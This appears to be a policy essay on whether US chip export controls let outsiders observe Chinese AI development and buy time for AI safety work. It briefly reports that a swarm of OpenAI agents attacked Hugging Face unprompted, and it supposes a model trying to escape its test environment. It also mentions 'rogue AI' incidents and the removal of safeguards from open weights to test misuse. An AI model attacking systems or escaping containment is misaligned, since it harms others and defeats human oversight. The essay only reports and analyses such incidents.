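Many of the same methods work for AI, though some facts are much easier to observe than others. The number of chips is among the easier ones. China publishes a total for national computing capacity, which *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives as 788 exaflops in June 2025, equal to roughly 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which suit AI, so it is not comparable with Linpack results. A national total also does not show which developers can use the chips, or how many are idle.

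Researchers can also estimate an individual data centre's computing capacity from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof shows roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. If researchers know which chips are there, they can convert that power into computing capacity. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and satellite images, then checks them against any building permits.

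This works less well in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, shows 86 sites, three of them Chinese. Globaia attributes this to the limits of what anyone can verify from open sources and warns against reading the map as a count of where computing power is. Power use also cannot show what a building is for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a weather simulation can look much like a training run from outside, and that no published study measures how often observers using such methods would mistake one for the other.

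Analysts estimate the total supply of Chinese-made chips by looking for a scarce part. Every Huawei AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, so they estimate how much usable memory Huawei can get and, from that, the most chips it could finish. A secret stockpile or a large smuggling route would make the estimate too low. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 73-fold advantage in this memory to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows.

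Rented chips are the biggest gap in the count of China's computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. The share used by Chinese customers is not public. If the companies track it, they do not appear to share the figures with the US government either.

### Training runs, tests and accidents

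Outsiders learn about training runs mostly from the developers. DeepSeek published the number of chips it used for its V3 model, and Meituan announced that it had trained a very large model on domestic chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* draws indirect evidence from which chips employers wanted applicants to know how to program. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main stage of training a large model. One exception is an image generator from Z.ai, which was trained entirely on domestic chips but is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models.

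Outsiders sometimes learn about Chinese AI from leaks. In one leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder spoke in unusual detail about Huawei's hardware and his company's computing power, and Tech Buzz China checked several of the claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. Leaks are valuable because they can include complaints and failures that a company would leave out of an announcement. But outsiders cannot choose which company a leak comes from, and a founder talking about a supplier may have reasons to exaggerate.

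A released model's abilities are the easiest thing to check, and British and American government testers have done so repeatedly. Outsiders know much less about what Chinese companies find in their own tests, because few publish the results.

Accidents are even harder for outsiders to see. Chinese regulations require some incidents to be reported to Chinese authorities, but foreigners see the reports only if an official or the company publishes them. If a model in Hangzhou tried to escape its test environment, the incident could remain unknown abroad for years, and foreign developers with a similar model would not be warned. Britain similarly kept Penney's report on Windscale secret for about three decades.

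Outsiders can see almost nothing of a model that a company never releases. Counting a developer's chips gives an upper limit on what it could have trained, since a developer with 2,000 chips cannot secretly train a model that needs 100,000. But the count may miss rented or smuggled chips, which could raise the limit a great deal.

### What open weights reveal

Critics who say the controls have made Chinese AI harder to observe have to account for the many open-weight models that China's leading developers publish. Anyone with enough hardware can download one and test it for as long as they like. They can remove its safeguards to see what it would do for a criminal, or examine its internal workings. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that downloadable weights allow this kind of local audit, whereas testing a model that runs on its developer's computers may reveal the tester's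 questions to the developer. The developer also cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

"Enough hardware" is a real restriction for the largest models. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and running the model would take more. Government institutes and large companies can manage this, but most university researchers would need to rent the chips.

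Outsiders can also learn fairly little from a model's weights about how it was made. A common estimate of the computing power used to train a model multiplies the number of parameters it uses at each step by the amount of training text, then by six. Outsiders can get the first number from the weights, but they have to take the developer's word for the second. They can't tell from the weights which chips the developer used, whether the model was trained on an American model's answers, how many earlier attempts failed or what went wrong. Developers who release weights decide separately whether to publish their data and training programs.

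The most serious limitation is that a company chooses which models to release. DeepSeek's policy sets its strictest conditions for publishing the weights of models that match the leading closed ones. This is a sensible precaution, but foreigners might lose sight of Chinese models just as those models reach the frontier. A foreign tester who found DeepSeek's latest public model unremarkable would learn little about any models the company had not released.

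For now, open weights let outsiders learn more about what Chinese models can do than they could ever learn about a Soviet computer or an RBMK reactor. If a shortage of chips encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights, export controls have made the models' capabilities easier for outsiders to assess.

### How controls change the view

Before the controls, outsiders could track much of China's AI chip supply through its suppliers. Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors, and its customers had little reason to hide. A smuggled chip appears in the records as a sale to a company in Singapore or Malaysia, so China's total is too low and the other country's is too high.

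Chinese chips leave no records with foreign suppliers. Huawei is privately owned, and the LineShine case suggests that Chinese designers now keep the identity of a chip's manufacturer secret. The more Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, the more outsiders will depend on satellite images, leaks and estimates of memory supply.

The November 2026 rule on remote access could have a similar effect by moving Chinese training runs out of foreign data centres and into China. A data centre's operator can learn a lot about its customers without reading their data. According to Ansari, billing systems already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. In one set of experiments, software identified AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody was trying to disguise it. If a training run moves from Malaysia to Inner Mongolia, a Chinese operator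 will hold the evidence that the Malaysian or American government could otherwise have asked for.

The loss may be small at first, because neither government seems to have been collecting this evidence. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The new rule partly does this, because each licence application records an arrangement with large Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters must also report the sales to American-owned buyers that the rule exempts. Whether the rule reveals more than it hides will depend partly on how many licences the government grants. If it refuses nearly all of them, customers will have good reason to disguise who they are instead of applying.

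Export controls that allow some sales can produce information that an outright ban would not. Applicants for licences to export Nvidia's H200, for example, had to name any remote users in China. But licensing only produces information about trade that takes place, and this source began to dwindle when Nvidia stopped shipping the chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Another proposal would use AI chips themselves to help show where they are. The Chip Security Act, which was going through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that the chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

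One way to confirm that a chip is where it should be relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from a chip less than 500 kilometres away. Nobody can fake a shorter distance by speeding up the signal. A slow reply may mean that the chip is abroad or only that the network is busy. The method also cannot find a chip that has disappeared.

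Even so, regular checks would let officials discover missing shipments much sooner. At present they may find out only when an investigator visits an empty warehouse. The checks would not cover Chinese-made chips, and they might not work on chips already smuggled into China. They would also give Chinese buyers another reason to distrust American hardware, so officials could see more of where Nvidia's chips go while more of the market shifts to Huawei's.

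Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal how it is being used. A chip could in principle also count its own calculations, which would reveal large training runs. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then China may be making most of its own chips. An agreement between the two governments could extend these checks to Chinese hardware, giving access that neither could get through export controls alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could help verify such an agreement.

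### Are American laboratories easier to see?

American AI companies are also secretive, even though they are not under an embargo. Most of the large cloud companies do not submit their AI computers to the TOP500 ranking. Reuters cites a 2025 study that found one of these computers, xAI's Colossus, was probably already more powerful than the US government's fastest machine. Goodrich thought that LineShine would not make the top five if the cloud companies took part. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence of fear of sanctions unless the people involved give that as the reason, as China's scientists did.

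The table compares what the public can learn about leading developers in the two countries.

| Subject | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Satellite images, memory estimates, few permits | Satellite images, permits, regulatory filings |
| Training runs | Technical papers, job adverts, leaks | Company statements, few technical details |
| Abilities of released models | Anyone can test the weights of many models | Customers can test most models through the developer's service |
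| Internal safety tests | A few published results | Fuller published frameworks |
| Accidents | Little detail | Some detailed reports, which companies choose to publish |
| Unreleased models | Almost nothing | Occasional announcements |

Outsiders can count AI chips more easily in the United States than in China, but the advantage is limited. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that rules on publishing construction plans vary from state to state, and that in November 2025 Epoch AI's map covered only about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses regulatory filings to describe a site with the computing power of about 199,000 H100s, more than twice the size of Huawei's site at Horinger, but it lists Google DeepMind as the site's user with the label "speculative".

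American companies' advantage over Chinese ones in openness to outsiders is clearest on accidents and safety plans, because of OpenAI's incident reports and California's disclosure law. Chinese models themselves are often easier to study, because testers can examine the inner workings of a Chinese open-weight model but can only send prompts to a closed American one.

Governments can see more than the public. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some American models before release, but only because the developers agree. Ansari finds that the American, British and European rules and arrangements on computing power all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

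## Do compute controls buy time for AI safety?

The argument that compute controls buy time for safety has four steps. First, the controls widen the gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers. Second, the wider gap lengthens the Americans' lead, so Chinese developers take longer to match what the Americans can do now. Third, the Americans use part of that lead to work on safety. Fourth, that work makes AI less dangerous before the Chinese developers catch up. If any step fails, the controls don't buy time for safety, though they may still do other things their supporters want, such as slowing China's military use of AI.

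### Amodei's case for a lead

Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, whereas export controls lengthen the lead without reducing that time. In his example, American developers have a two-year lead and spend six months of it on safety.

Amodei was also answering opponents of American AI safety laws, who said that if the United States slowed down, China would jump ahead. He called this "absolutely correct" and hoped that a longer lead would let the United States regulate without falling behind. He said that one law could cover all American developers, but that no law binds both the United States and China. He expected little from talks with China unless someone could show convincingly that AI was about to endanger civilisation, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first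 task was to find that evidence.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

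He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are a much better subject, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes the last step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable,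 and instead proposes American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

In the 2025 version of his argument, the controls were meant to create a lead that the Americans could use. In the 2026 version, they are also meant to stop China from catching up while the Americans deliberately slow down.

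### How much wider could the gap become?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares estimates of all the AI computing power installed in the United States with estimates of all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. It examines two American policies.

Under strict enforcement, the government would stop smuggling and most remote rental, and would withdraw the licences to sell H200 chips to China. This would widen the gap in 2027 from 6 to 12 times. By 2030 the gap would be 17 times if China's own chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew quickly.

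Under a deal-making policy, Chinese firms would rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The gap would peak at 7 times in 2027, then fall to 5 times by 2030, or to 3 times if Chinese chipmakers did well. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree with one another.

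By 2030, Chinese chip production could affect the compute gap as much as American policy does. Strict enforcement combined with fast Chinese production leads to the same fivefold gap as deal-making combined with slow production.

### From a gap to a lead

A gap in computing power does not directly show how long the follower needs to catch up. That depends on how fast the follower is growing. Developers get more out of their computers every year both by adding chips and by finding more efficient methods. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute". If the follower's effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, then:

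lead in years = ln(gap) / ln(follower's yearly growth in effective compute)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the number of years the follower needs to multiply its effective compute by the size of the gap. If the gap is 100-fold and the follower's effective compute grows tenfold each year, it needs two years.

If the follower's hardware grows fourfold each year and its efficiency sixfold, its effective compute grows 24-fold. If its hardware only doubles each year, its effective compute grows 12-fold. Both growth rates are assumptions, and the table applies them to Rhodium's gaps.

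| Rhodium scenario | Gap | Lead if the follower grows 24 times a year | Lead if it grows 12 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, without strict enforcement | 6 | 6.8 months | 8.7 months |
| 2027, strict enforcement | 12 | 9.4 months | 12 months |
| 2030, strict enforcement, slow Chinese chip production | 17 | 10.7 months | 13.7 months |
| 2030, strict enforcement, fast Chinese chip production | 5 | 6.1 months | 7.8 months |
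| 2030, deal-making, slow Chinese chip production | 5 | 6.1 months | 7.8 months |
| 2030, deal-making, fast Chinese chip production | 3 | 4.1 months | 5.3 months |

On these assumptions, strict enforcement in 2027 adds only about three months to the lead. Each doubling of the gap adds the same amount of time, so a long lead requires a very large gap. The two-year lead in Amodei's example would need a 576-fold gap if the follower grows 24-fold a year, or a 144-fold gap if it grows 12-fold. American officials once measured their lead over Soviet electronics in years, but AI improves so fast that even a twelvefold advantage in chips gives a lead of at most a year.

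Six months of safety work would use up most of a 9.4-month lead. If the Americans spent a quarter of that lead on safety, as in Amodei's example, they would have two to three months for that work.

These leads are shorter than some others in the debate. Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months if the government closes the loopholes in the controls and stops distillation. It cites an estimate that the United States could have 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which is a lead of 9 to 12 months under the formula. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which implies that the follower grows only 3 to 10 times a year.

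The follower's growth rate therefore matters at least as much as the gap. With a 12-fold gap, the lead would reach two years if Chinese effective compute grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Strict controls could slow growth toward that rate, because they limit how many chips China adds each year as well as how many it has. Blocking distillation could also slow efficiency gains. The formula may understate what a thorough embargo could achieve, but the embargo would have to slow Chinese progress a great deal.

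Outside estimates of the current lead are close to these results. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China and has roughly seven times the computing power. The formula gives a lead of 7.3 to 9.4 months for that gap in computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The agreement is partly luck, since the real lead also depends on distillation, talent and how well each side uses its chips.

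### What installed chips do not measure

The gap Rhodium reports covers every AI chip in use, but developers use only some of their chips to build better models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies had spent only a fraction of their computing power on training frontier models. China's shortage therefore affects its best model less than it affects how widely it can deploy AI, how many approaches it can try, and how much it can sell abroad.

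The number of chips that one developer can bring together also matters. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the Americans. It judged that China had enough chips for a training run using about 100,000, as many as the leading American runs it considered, and possibly for runs several times larger. But if current trends continue, a frontier model in 2030 will need millions. If CSIS is right, the controls do little to hold back China's best model at first, but much more later.

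Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. In the formula, a 3.5-fold gap corresponds to about five or six months.

Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research, because a laboratory can then turn extra chips into extra researchers and run more experiments at once. The gain is less than proportional, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. An American laboratory that had this advantage could match its Chinese counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety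 and security. In this account, the Americans can do safety work while keeping their lead, instead of using up a fixed number of months.

That would make the controls much more useful for safety than the table suggests, but it depends on a rough estimate of how extra chips speed up research. It also assumes that the two laboratories start with equally capable models.

### Smuggled chips and copied methods

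The controls can widen the gap only if they keep chips out of Chinese hands. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. That is almost nine times what Huawei's Horinger site uses, and enough to run roughly a million H100s. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought they could stop larger purchases, since a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars. China as a whole seems to have obtained about that many anyway.

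Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Better enforcement could therefore widen the American lead considerably. The US government has begun trying to improve enforcement, and on 23 November it put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its Entity List.

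Copying is harder to stop. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the algorithms behind them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that leads in AI last months, not years. But test scores are a poor measure of time, because two models that have nearly mastered a test will score similarly even if one is far ahead on harder work.

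Anthropic replies that copying also takes chips. A developer needs a minimum amount of computing power to distil another model effectively, and it also needs computing power for the experiments that help it find better algorithms of its own. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer has not released, so an American company that held back its best model for six months would protect part of its lead.

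Compute controls would not stop a spy from stealing a model's weights. Parrack says that the leading laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state, and that a slower pace would give them time to do so. They might have to spend the first months of any lead protecting it.

### Would American companies use the time?

Even if China is far behind, American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason not to slow down, because they compete with each other for customers and investors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, said that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

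The fear of China that justifies the controls can also weaken safety rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. His examples include President Trump's dismissal of AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and similar arguments from AI companies. American politicians who hold this belief might respond to a longer lead by trying to extend it further.

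Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown now could keep it ahead.

Amodei proposes legislation that would bind all American developers, since voluntary limits would penalise any company that kept to them. He admits that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his September essay, but Congress has not passed such a law.

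There are some signs that companies will accept delays. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put off some training for safety reasons. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have also delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might add little delay overall if it prevents such setbacks. However, a company that stops because its agents have broken into someone else's computers is hardly using its lead over Chinese developers, since it might have had to stop even if they had been level with it.

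Many precautions need almost no lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules American lawmakers were debating in 2025, together with the likely next round, would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times, which by the formula shortens the lead by two or three days. American companies could therefore carry out ordinary testing, disclosure and audits whether or not the controls work. The controls matter for safety mainly if the companies want to hold back their models for months.

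### Would the work reduce the risk in time?

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a small example of the argument. In April 2026 the company gave the model, which is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected partners before releasing anything similar to the public. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By July the Chinese model Kimi K3 could also carry out some network attacks, so defenders had a head start of a few months, which some used well.

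Fixing bugs is an unusually good use of a short lead, because a fix protects users against every attacker, whichever model found the bug. Research on keeping AI under human control, however, may take years, and nobody knows in advance how many. Amodei hopes for one or two extra years of such work, but the total lead shown in the table is about a year at best.

The research also has to reach the developers who come second. If Americans spend six months making their model safe and a Chinese company then builds an equally capable one without the same care, the controls will only have delayed the dangerous model. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. The embargo doesn't stop Chinese developers from reading published methods, though they might not use them. The Americans could also use their own models to defend against careless or malicious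 ones, as in the Firefox case.

This step is the hardest to judge. The Firefox example suggests that a few months can reduce some risks of misuse, but no comparable example exists for the risk of losing control of AI.

### Would China hurry, or refuse to talk?

A developer that knows it is behind may skip precautions to catch up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might treat this as an emergency. If it hurried, some of the risk that American developers removed from their models would reappear in Chinese ones. British reactor engineers worked under similar pressure after 1946.

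Some people conclude that the United States should keep its lead modest so that Beijing does not panic. Astral Codex Ten rejects this as too clever because it gives up a lead now to have one later. China has been trying to make its own chips for many years anyway, and hurrying cannot easily make up for a shortage of them. But a shortage does not stop a company from releasing a model without testing it, so the concern about panic is partly valid even if the controls work.

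The controls could also make China less willing to discuss safety. The writer Zilan Qian raises this objection, and Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* sets it out and replies to it. Qian argues that Americans damage their own efforts when they call the controls a safety measure, because Chinese researchers see a policy that harms their country. China has little reason to take safety advice from a government that is trying to hold it back.

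Silicon Ranch concedes much of this. People in many countries might agree that it would be safer if fewer groups had powerful AI, but they disagree about which groups those should be. It replies that the American government can impose controls while independent groups talk to Chinese developers. Some of those talks have made progress while the controls were in force. China also has its own reasons to avoid a disaster.

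Anthropic goes further and argues that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The Shenzhen summit partly fits both views. New controls did not prevent it, but it produced only modest steps. A Chinese government that expected to stay behind might see little point in agreeing to more.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers keep building on Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei has fewer customers and Washington can still threaten to cut off access. Nvidia would also earn more. Huang sees recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI, so he has less reason to think a few months' lead could be decisive.

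Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that over 10 to 15 years the controls probably would help China build a competitive chip industry. But he expected the dangerous period to fall between 2026 and 2030, and thought policy should aim at those years. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A strong Huawei in 2038 matters a great deal if AI becomes dangerous slowly, but it matters less than the chips China can get now if AI becomes dangerous by 2030.

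Astral Codex Ten doubts that sales would make China dependent, because China would use American chips while developing its own. Beijing has tried to discourage purchases of the H200, which supports this view. The blog also cites a calculation that large-scale chip sales could reduce the American advantage to about two times, which would be worth only about three months of lead. But Chinese companies have kept buying American chips when they could, so some dependence exists, and sales might preserve it for a while.

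### Trading access for safety terms

Another option, suggested in Silicon Ranch, is to ban chip sales to China but give Chinese developers broad access to American chips through cloud companies, which would watch for dangerous work. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once, whereas nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. Amodei made the same point to ChinaTalk in 2025 and was less worried about rented chips than exported ones. He still wanted to stop large-scale rental eventually, because a customer that loses access keeps any model it has already trained.

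Washington could ask for safety tests or incident reports in return for access, and it would learn more about Chinese training runs, but its lead would shrink. In Rhodium's deal-making scenario, Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies, and the gap in 2030 is 3 to 5 times. That estimate does not depend on any safety terms, so a government could give up part of its lead and gain nothing for safety unless it negotiated those terms separately.

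China might also refuse, because its companies would have to let American firms watch their work, which Silicon Ranch admits they would probably find condescending. Chatham House is sceptical of using the controls in negotiations and argues that they will not, by themselves, stop China from developing advanced AI. The American rule of November 2026 goes in the opposite direction by restricting remote rental.

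### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown would deal with the danger more directly, because it would not depend on one side staying ahead. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group in Washington, urged the two governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty soon, but thought recent incidents with rogue AI had made talks urgent.

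A slowdown would also turn the existing compute gap into a longer lead. If both sides limited the growth of their effective compute to a factor of three a year, a sixfold gap would equal a lead of about 20 months, and a twelvefold gap about 27 months. Amodei's two-year lead would then be achievable. In practice, governments could count chips much more easily than they could limit the discovery of more efficient methods.

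The United States and China would have to check that neither was cheating, and the available methods are much better at locating chips than at showing what the chips compute. Amodei insists on verification for this reason. Parrack is less worried about the risk to the United States, which could still deploy far more AI than China even if the two countries' best models were equally capable.

A longer lead makes a joint slowdown attractive to Americans but gives China a reason to reject it. Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind for longer, and its foreign ministry has already dismissed Amodei's proposal. China might want chips in exchange, which Amodei's plan rules out. The United States would then have to choose between a larger gap in computing power and an agreement that made the gap less important.
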